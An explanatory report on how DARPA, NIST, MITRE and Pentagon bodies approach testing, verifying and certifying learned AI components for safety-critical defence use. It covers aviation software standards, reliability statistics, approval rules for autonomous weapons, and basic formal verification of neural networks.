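# DARPA, NIST and MITRE research on assuring and certifying AI for safety-critical defence use

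## Why are AI systems hard to certify for military use?

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements and may enter use. The decision rests on assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. For aircraft software, engineers have long built that confidence by writing a detailed specification of what a program must do and then checking the program against it piece by piece. This method is hard to apply to AI systems because they usually depend on a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and nobody has written a detailed specification to check it against.

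The American organisations DARPA, NIST and MITRE do much of the public research on this problem, but none of them certifies weapons. The military services and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) make certification decisions under their own approval rules.

### DARPA, NIST and MITRE

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. The Pentagon created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik and partly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, to fund promising ideas that needed longer to develop. Congress funds the agency from the defence budget. It received just under $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the trade outlet I-Connect007. That was about 3% of the Pentagon's total budget for research,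 development and testing that year, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts at $143.7 billion. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so its programme managers hire companies and universities, mostly for programmes of several years. It also offers prizes of up to $10 million and small early awards meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". DARPA can enforce its contracts, but it cannot make the Army, the Navy or the Air Force adopt what the contractors produce.

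The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Department of Commerce's measurement laboratory, and Congress funds it through the department's budget. In computing, it writes guidelines, benchmarks and test methods. NIST (2026) counts more than 25 recommended actions that name it in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, including one to build and maintain evaluations of AI models that bear on national security. Compliance with nearly everything it publishes on AI is voluntary. One family of NIST standards, on matters such as encryption, binds federal agencies, but the law exempts national security systems, which include weapons and military command and control. NIST also cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In March 2026 its testing centre, now called CAISSI, had access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) through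 memoranda of understanding with their developers.

MITRE is a private non-profit company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory in 1958 to continue engineering SAGE, the computer network that linked American air-defence radars. Today it runs several federally funded research and development centres. The operator of such a centre works for a government sponsor over many years and sees data that ordinary vendors do not. In return, it may not use that position to compete with them. MITRE's sponsors, including the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and NIST, pay for the work from their own budgets. MITRE's recommendations bind a manufacturer only once the sponsor has written them into a contract or a rule, and the same is true of most NIST publications.

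In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal bodies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Several names changed as a result, including that of NIST's centre, formerly CAISI. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office.

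### How engineers certify conventional software

The standard reference for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which the Federal Aviation Administration accepts as a way to show that software meets its rules. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft first gives each piece of software a level based on the worst result of its failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

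Most of those objectives concern a chain of documents. Engineers derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for the aircraft system, then derive low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Every link must be traceable in both directions, so that an inspector can start from a requirement and find the lines of code that implement it, or start from a line and find the requirement it implements.

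Testers write tests and expected results from the requirements, not the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision such as "landing gear down and speed below the limit" can change the outcome by itself. If no test has reached a piece of code, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code performs a function that nobody asked for.

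None of this yields a failure rate. The software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quoted the usual requirement for civil transport aircraft as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, or one in a billion hours, and noted that the figure excluded software faults. They thought this exclusion indefensible wherever engineers quantify the other risks. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled having paraphrased the position of DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, as follows: the probability must be very low, nobody can prove in practice that it is, and so certifiers will use some other, insufficient method. Some people called this a caricature. Others agreed that no one can demonstrate the number, but concluded that the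 standard was therefore right to do without it. The dispute was about how far a disciplined process can substitute for a measured failure rate, and it matters for AI because a learned component does not go through most of that process.

Military programmes also apply MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 system safety standard. Engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one for severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and for probability, from frequent to improbable. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level, which determines the seniority of the official who must sign to accept any risk that remains after the design has been improved. In the standard's example figures, "improbable" means a probability of less than one in a million over the life of an item.

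The matrix is different for software. The stated reason is that engineers cannot use historical data to estimate how likely a single software function is to fail. Instead, they grade how much control the software has over the hazard and combine that grade with the severity to set the required level of rigour. At the highest level, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.

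An aircraft also needs an airworthiness decision. The Federal Aviation Administration makes it for civil aircraft, while the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each make it for their own. The three services share a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which lists criteria for areas including structures, engines, flight control and software. For each aircraft type, engineers select the criteria that apply, agree with the airworthiness authority on what would count as meeting them, and submit analyses and test reports. The evidence on software often includes DO-178C records. If the evidence falls short, the authority can refuse approval, or it can allow flight within limits, such as over an empty range or with a safety pilot on board, if a responsible official accepts the risk. Experimental AI can fly because of this flexibility, which has no close equivalent in airline service.

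### Where the method breaks for a learned component

Engineers can write a high-level requirement that states the task and operating conditions for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. For example, in daylight, in stated weather and within a stated distance, the network must locate the runway to within a set number of metres on a set number of approaches out of a thousand. But they cannot write the low-level requirements that should follow, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels make up a runway in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. That is why they train a network instead. The training images stand in for the missing requirements, but an inspector cannot trace any one of the network's millions of numerical weights to a requirement that explains what it is for.

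Test coverage measurement fails less visibly. The program that runs a network is short and mostly loops of multiplication and addition, so a single image can exercise nearly every line of it. A test team could report full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network behaves in fog. Coverage analysis also misses unintended functions, because unwanted behaviour learned in training is stored in the weights and leaves no unexecuted line of code. Engineers can still take the program through DO-178C, since it is ordinary software, but this gives them good evidence only that the aircraft computes the network correctly, not that the network's outputs about runways are correct.

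Learned components have difficulty meeting the level of rigour in MIL-STD-882E. The standard calls for analysis of the design and code of software that acts alone on a catastrophic hazard, and a learned component contains little that this analysis can examine. Severity can be rated as it is for other software, since flying into the ground beside the runway is equally bad whatever kind of software caused it.

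Other sources of engineering confidence, several of which Littlewood and Strigini listed in 1993, are also weaker. A mechanical engineer can test a part under more load than it will ever carry and infer that it will survive the normal load. Software has no equivalent test, because its failures come from particular, unobvious combinations of events and seldom from too much of any one thing. Engineers also gain confidence when a new design differs little from a trusted one, but retraining can shift weights throughout a network, leaving no short list of altered parts to examine. A third source is the record of the developers and their methods. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that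 the next product misses its target. That is far above one in a billion, and few developers of military AI have ten comparable projects to point to.

Designers can constrain a learned component with a runtime monitor, a simpler, trusted component that takes over when the system is about to cross a limit. Aviation bodies have also been working on standards for machine learning. Without these measures, the evidence for certifying the learned component itself comes mostly from testing it and counting failures.

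### What "stochastic" means

A system is stochastic if engineers can give only a probability that it will work correctly in use. People apply the word to quite different machines, and the differences affect what engineers can learn from testing them.

A generative language model is stochastic because it draws each next word from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A tester learns little from a single pass and needs to repeat the identical test many times. Operators can remove most of the variation by having the model always choose the most probable word. However, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding differences can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

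With its weights fixed, the runway network can be deterministic, so that the same image gives the same answer every time. But nobody can list in advance the images it will get wrong, or predict when the aircraft will encounter them. Ordinary software has the same problem. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out, and that a program either handles a given input correctly or does not. But because inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence, the program produces errors "in a stochastic manner". A conventional autopilot with a hidden bug and a network with a blind spot therefore look alike from outside, but the autopilot's engineers can trace the bug to a line of code and correct it. They also have the chain of requirements as a separate reason to think that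 few bugs remain.

A system that keeps learning after release is even harder to certify, because its failure rate may change in service and earlier tests apply to a version that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini described a milder form of this problem with bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and they saw no way to regain confidence except a long new run without failure. A component that updates itself every week would never complete such a run. Programmes can avoid this problem by freezing the weights and treating each retrained version as a new product, but they must then repeat the tests each time.

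### How much a perfect test record proves

If a component has probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1%. Butler and Finelli's model of a program that receives a steady stream of inputs gives the same rule, with hours in place of trials.

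| Failure rate to be shown (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft, flying day and night | 100 aircraft, flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row is the civil requirement. Littlewood and Strigini showed why it is so strict. If a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

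Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure in a case ten times stricter, where the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was over 1.1 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. They judged that the cost of such equipment rarely allows testers to use more than ten units.

Fixing faults as they are found does not make the test programme practical, because the faults that cause the most failures appear early and leave many that rarely cause one. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if each program kept improving at its observed rate indefinitely, finding just the last bug before reaching the target would take between 45,000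 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average wait then expected before the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the wait expected at that point.

Knowledge of a system's design may also justify some confidence in it. Littlewood and Strigini allowed for this with a Bayesian calculation, in which test results update a prior belief. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds on a million hours after a test of only a thousand, the observer must have been nearly that confident before the test began. For conventional software, the chain of requirements and code reviews is supposed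 to justify such confidence, although Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the field had collected little hard evidence that it does. It is hard to say what would justify such confidence in a learned component.

In experiments with conventional programs, taking a majority vote among several independently built versions improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a thousand, all three would fail together on only one in a billion. But some inputs are difficult for every version, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Networks trained on overlapping collections of images could well share difficult inputs in the same way.

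### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n rule holds only if the failure probability stays constant, the trials are independent, the test inputs resemble those of actual use, and the testers recognise every failure. For military AI, each of these conditions is open to doubt. Successive frames from one camera are nearly identical, so a million frames from ten flights may be worth little more than ten trials. Distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a system was trained or tested and the data it encounters in use, is routine in war. A network tested over one country in summer may be used over another in winter, against an opponent who is trying to disguise itself. The rule then gives a correct bound for conditions that no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the reliability of any software depends on the environment in which it is used, and they knew of no way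 to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

Some of the assumptions overstate the problem. The table counts hours of operation, which testers can sometimes run through faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the ten-hour-mission target would take about 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second. They also warned that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that somebody has to check the answers. By 2011 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but thought the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. For a learned component that uses a camera, the value of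 such tests depends on whether the simulated pictures are close enough to real ones.

One in a billion is not the universal military standard either. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a simpler, more conservative design may fail less often but be more vulnerable to the enemy. If the requirement is one failure in a thousand hours, 3,000 hours without failure are enough to show that a system meets it, and a test programme can run that many. Rob Ashmore of Britain's defence laboratory argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify the reliability of ordinary software in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini disowned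 the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability that can be shown depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. When the evidence cannot show that a system meets its requirement, Littlewood and Strigini saw two honest options, to keep the system out of service or to lower the requirement openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

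## Who decides that a military AI system may be fielded?

No single official certifies a military AI system. An Army ground vehicle that drives itself, for example, might use a learned component to recognise people, obstacles and other vehicles in camera images. Before a unit receives the vehicle, officials in separate chains of command each judge one part of the evidence. An acquisition official, called the milestone decision authority, then decides whether the programme proceeds. The Army can make almost all of these decisions itself if the vehicle only carries supplies. If it carries a gun and can choose its own targets, it normally needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development and from three again before fielding.

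| Question | Who answers it | Main evidence | Reliability figure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it meet its specification? | Programme manager, then the milestone decision authority | Laboratory, simulation and range tests | Set by each programme |
| Is the remaining safety risk acceptable? | An official whose rank depends on the risk | Hazard analysis | Probability bands for hardware, none for software |
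| Is it secure enough to operate? | Authorising official | Assessment of security controls | None |
| Does it work in realistic use? | Service test agency reports, milestone decision authority decides | Trials with troops, withheld test data | Set by each programme |
| May an autonomous weapon be developed, and later fielded? | Three senior officials each time | Test results, legal review, training and safety plans | "Sufficient confidence", with no figure |

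### Developmental testing and safety

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. They run the recognition software on stored images and then in simulation, before driving the vehicle on a range. The programme manager is in charge of this testing. For the largest programmes it oversees, the office of the under secretary for research and engineering also approves the test strategy. For others it oversees, the office analyses the data independently and advises the milestone decision authority.

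Each programme sets its own numerical targets. Army vehicle programmes usually set a required distance between breakdowns, and one could set a required detection rate for the cameras in the same way, but no general Pentagon rule fixes that rate. There is also no binding method for measuring it at this stage. Slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, separate instructions and manuals, which set out what programmes must do, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it. The main documents on developmental testing of AI are guidebooks: the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the department's companion volume on autonomous systems (2025). On its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the responsible Department of Defense office acknowledges that many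 AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the tools for assessing them are still emerging.

Safety engineers rate the vehicle's hazards under MIL-STD-882E. The programme manager can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's acquisition chief. Before soldiers take part in trials, the Army Test and Evaluation Command must issue a safety release, which states the hazards and any limits on use, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from people on foot. These limits can make a vehicle with an unreliable camera system safe enough to test, but it may still be unsafe when a unit in combat needs to drive faster.

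### Cybersecurity authorisation

The vehicle carries computers and radios, so it also needs an authorisation to operate. A senior official in the service, the authorising official, grants it if they judge the remaining cybersecurity risk acceptable. In the process the Pentagon has used for most of the past decade, the programme first rates the harm that would follow if someone stole the system's data, altered it or made it unavailable. Engineers then select security controls to match, mostly from a catalogue that NIST maintains. Assessors check whether the controls work, and the programme lists the remaining weaknesses and when it will fix them. The official can authorise the system with or without conditions, allow it to run only for a test, or refuse.

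These controls cover matters such as who can log in, how the system encrypts its messages and how quickly engineers install security patches. A vehicle could satisfy them all and still misclassify a child as a bush. The authorisation is useful evidence that nobody has tampered with the learned component, but it is little evidence of how well the component worked in the first place.

Programme offices have complained for years that authorisation takes too long. In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automated checks and continuous monitoring and less on periodic paperwork. The Pentagon has since issued a new manual on testing cybersecurity during development, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026). *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software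 development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a separate procedure for "Accelerated Mission Software", which covers software that developers write with AI assistance, took effect on 8 September 2026.

### Operational testing

Operational testers check whether ordinary soldiers can do their job with the vehicle in realistic conditions. They work for an agency outside the programme office, in this case the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post that Congress created in 1983, sits above the service agencies. The director approves the test plans of major programmes and any others placed under oversight, and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing and the director has reported. The director has no veto, so the Pentagon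 may still buy a system after a bad report.

The rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December and seems not to have been replaced. Developers use a training set to fit the model and a validation set to tune it. They share a further test set with the testers so that both measure performance in the same way. The manual's most important requirement is that the testers also hold an independent test set, which has no items in common with the others and which the developers never see. This set must represent the conditions of use and include erroneous inputs and examples unlike the training data. Without it, a developer could tune the model, even unintentionally, to do well on the data used to judge it.

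Testers then have to decide whether they have tested enough. The manual gives two kinds of measure as examples. One compares the test data with the training data, since a model tested only on near-copies of its training images has barely been tested. The other compares the test data with the conditions where the system will be used, to find missing combinations. For example, a test set might contain many images with snow and many taken at dusk, but none of snow at dusk.

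Test plans must name performance measures such as precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that it finds. Precision is hard to interpret because it depends on how common real targets are. Suppose the vehicle's software detects 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 95%. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, it will on average correctly flag 0.95 vehicles in every hundred and wrongly flag 4.95, so its precision falls to about 16%. About five out of six alarms are then false, and a soldier who trusted the test score would be badly misled.

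The manual therefore directs testers to evaluate the whole system, not just the model. They must examine whether users can predict what the vehicle will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether users notice and react when it misbehaves. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and technical details of the model. Monitoring must continue after fielding, with plans to detect drift in the incoming data and, if necessary, return to an earlier version.

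The manual sets no pass mark. Testers judge the model against measures fixed in the programme's own requirements. This is partly sensible because a supply vehicle on an empty range and a gun in a town should not have to meet the same figure. But each programme must work out how demanding its figure should be and whether its test is large enough to show that the system meets it. For example, by the 3/n rule, 600 independent encounters without a wrong identification would support a claim that the failure probability is at most 0.5%.

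The procedures also cover only part of current AI. They concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because its test methods are the most mature. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types", until suitable procedures exist. Even so, test plans must account for hallucinations, which are typical of generative models. If the vehicle's camera software was trained on labelled images but its driving policy was trained by reinforcement learning, testers would have detailed AI procedures only for the camera software. They would still have to test the whole vehicle under the general rules.

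### Test guidance and software from the AI office

Few test agencies employ many machine-learning specialists, so the Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, supplies tools and guidance on testing AI. The manual and the directive on autonomous weapons both make it responsible for that guidance, but it does not decide whether the Army's vehicle passes.

Its main software effort is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, a collection of mostly open-source programs for testing models that classify images or find objects in them. One program, DataEval, checks a set of images for duplicates, gaps and shifts. Another, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters images to imitate effects such as blur, haze or a different camera. Others generate images designed to mislead a model or highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced its answer. A common interface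 lets testers apply the same program to models from different companies.

For the ground vehicle, a tester could gradually add haze to find the level at which the detection rate falls below the Army's requirement. That gives a commander a usable limit, provided that the artificial haze resembles real haze. But the test measures only the camera software. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautioned that technical measures of a component or system may not correspond directly to performance in operations, and recommended revising the measures during testing. For example, a vehicle might miss a truck in one frame without consequence because it detects it a moment later, or it might identify everything correctly and still stop in the wrong place.

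### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires no approval for an unarmed vehicle, even if it drives entirely by itself. The directive applies once the Army adds a gun. The vehicle is then an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a soldier is watching and can stop it. If it engages only targets that an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

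An operator may select a single target or a particular group of targets. A weapon would remain semi-autonomous if ordered to attack one formation of tanks that the operator has picked out, but not if ordered to attack any tank of a certain model, because the machine would then decide which individual tanks to hit. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Contrary to a common belief, it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that this phrase never appears in the policy.

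Some autonomous weapons are also exempt. For example, if the vehicle's gun only shoots down drones that attack the vehicle, and an operator supervises the gun, the Army can approve it through its ordinary process. This is because the gun defends a deployed vehicle and fires at objects, not people. The programme should still document why the exemption applies.

For a vehicle that hunts targets by itself, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary, and the three officials check the finished weapon. They need evidence that:

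- the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- trained operators can understand it, activate it and switch it off;
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use;
- lawyers have reviewed it against the law of war.

Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, which the directive does not quantify. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, because a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. This duty seems to imply that such thresholds are possible, but the directive contains none, and the three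 approving officials have to decide for themselves what is acceptable.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected opponents differ substantially from those approved. For a learned component, officials have to judge whether each retraining changes it substantially, even though the code stays the same.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. The outlet suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or some had received waivers. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, a power that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as one of several loopholes carried over from the 2012 version. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons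 had been reviewed under the new version.

### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical behaviour

The reviewers must also confirm that a weapon's AI is consistent with the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of these is that AI should be "governable", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Engineers can test an off switch, but it is much harder to test whether a vehicle would behave as a conscientious commander would want when a civilian walks in front of its target.

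In 2024, DARPA started a programme on this problem called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV. It funds benchmarks, not weapons. Its seven contractors are trying to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous system can handle situations of that difficulty. One of them, CoVar, represents each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that both people and software can read. It aims to calculate a difficulty rating from this graph.

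For the armed vehicle, an easy scenario might be an enemy truck alone on an open road. Researchers could then add a civilian car, an ambiguous uniform or a lost radio link, and run thousands of variants in simulation. If the vehicle followed its commander's intent in nearly all the easy cases but began to fail at a certain difficulty rating, officials could forbid its use in anything harder. These results would be more informative than a general assurance that the vehicle is ethical.

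ASIMOV's ratings may not be reliable, because someone has to decide how much a nearby school adds to a scenario's difficulty, and experienced officers may disagree. DARPA has involved specialists in ethics and law from the beginning, which may help. The public accounts of the programme describe its methods but give no scores for a real vehicle or weapon, so it is too early to know whether two teams would rate the same scenario alike. A vehicle can also comply with the commander's intent as written when that intent was unwise. Directive 3000.09 does not require an ASIMOV score as evidence.

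### Staff cuts and the push for speed

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. He justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

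The cut halved the staff who check from outside the services whether a trial was demanding enough. It did not halve the Pentagon's capacity to test, because the service test agencies carry out the trials. It came less than six months after the same office issued Manual 5000.101, which added work on independent data and monitoring after release. The remaining 46 people can either oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely, and AI systems need more examination than most.

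Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further, treating slow testing, certification and cybersecurity authorisation as obstacles to clear with wartime urgency. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions. The board cannot waive the operational test of major programmes, because Congress wrote it into law. Manual 5000.101 and the senior review of autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, so they are more exposed to a waiver.

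The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the weapons directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to have been published. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which may conflict with its call for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It also gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, but again sets no numerical threshold.

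Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected that 90 days might be too short to analyse how the changes could endanger American troops. He worried partly that a country hosting American forces might restrict their bases or overflights if a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians there, and that an enemy who understood this could try to trick the weapon into doing so. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set up to speed the adoption of autonomous weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

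The Pentagon responds that delays in fielding defences also kill people. After Hegseth issued a directive to speed up defences against drones, a spokesperson for the task force in charge said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A memo in November 2026 aimed to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding these defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The argument is strong for this kind of weapon, because soldiers without a defence are already in danger and the target is a machine. But supervised defences against drones are often exempt from senior review, which leaves ordinary testing as the main safeguard.

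CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues more broadly that the United States cannot learn as quickly by deliberating as Russia does from every engagement in which it uses an autonomous system. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. The paper recommends experimenting immediately in American training exercises and systematically studying where the systems fail. This supports earlier and more frequent testing, but gives little support to cutting the number of people who assess the results. The paper also recommends that the directive cover software that selects targets and assigns them to separate weapons, since a review of only the drone or vehicle could miss where the decision to strike is made.

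According to CNAS, uncrewed vehicles could be tested faster without lowering the standard of evidence. Test ranges wrote many of their safety rules for vehicles with people inside. If nobody is on board, testers can accept more crashes and so run harder trials sooner, although bystanders and expensive equipment still need protection.

Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires notice of waivers, and it orders a cross-department team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. In July 2026, a Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves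 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If Congress makes the reports on approvals and waivers public, they could eventually show how often the Pentagon uses its senior review and how often it waives it.

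## Can a learned component be proved safe?

Testing shows how a system behaved on the inputs tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system satisfies a written specification for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. If engineers could prove that a learned component never makes a dangerous mistake, they would not need the very long failure-free test runs that the 3/n rule requires. They can sometimes prove this for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. Proofs also exist for networks that interpret camera images, but they establish much less than a commander would want to know.

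DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, built tools for checking learned components and for limiting the harm when they fail. Its successors, ANSR (2022) and CLARA (2026), try to make the components easier to check by building logical rules into them.

### Assured Autonomy

In 2017, DARPA invited bidders to the opening meeting of a programme on "continual assurance" for autonomous systems, according to Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017). Engineers would make a provisional judgement during design, then monitor the system in operation and update the judgement as the system and its surroundings changed. At the time, they usually settled a system's assurance when they deployed it. DARPA wanted continual assurance because existing methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service, according to its *Assured Autonomy*. The programme gave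 priority to test problems involving military autonomous vehicles.

By June 2022 the programme had produced several kinds of tools, according to DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals for the next programme. Some use proofs or simulation to explore how a vehicle could behave. Others monitor a learned component in operation and start a recovery when it meets unexpected inputs or behaves oddly. The programme also built a framework for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about a system to the evidence for it.

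DARPA directs users to a public portal for the tools, and DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) shows that the Pentagon's operational test office knew of the work. There is no clear public evidence that a military service has relied on it to field a system. Adoption takes effort even for DARPA's tools for conventional software, where formal methods are much more mature. Albon's *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (2025) reported that the agency was still pushing the military to use more of them in February 2025.

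### How to prove something about a neural network

A proof needs a specification of what the output must or must not be, and an input range over which the specification has to hold. A verification tool then works out every output the network could produce from that range.

Suppose a single neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5). ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Training produced the numbers 1, −2 and 0.5. The specification requires the output to lie between 0 and 1.5.

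The sum inside the brackets is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives 1.5. It is smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which gives −1.5. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so these two calculations prove that the output lies between 0 and 1.5 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. The neuron therefore meets its specification.

For a whole network, the tool does this for each neuron in the first layer. It then uses the resulting ranges as inputs to the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the final range lies inside the specification, the tool has proved the property. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated range may include values the network can never produce.

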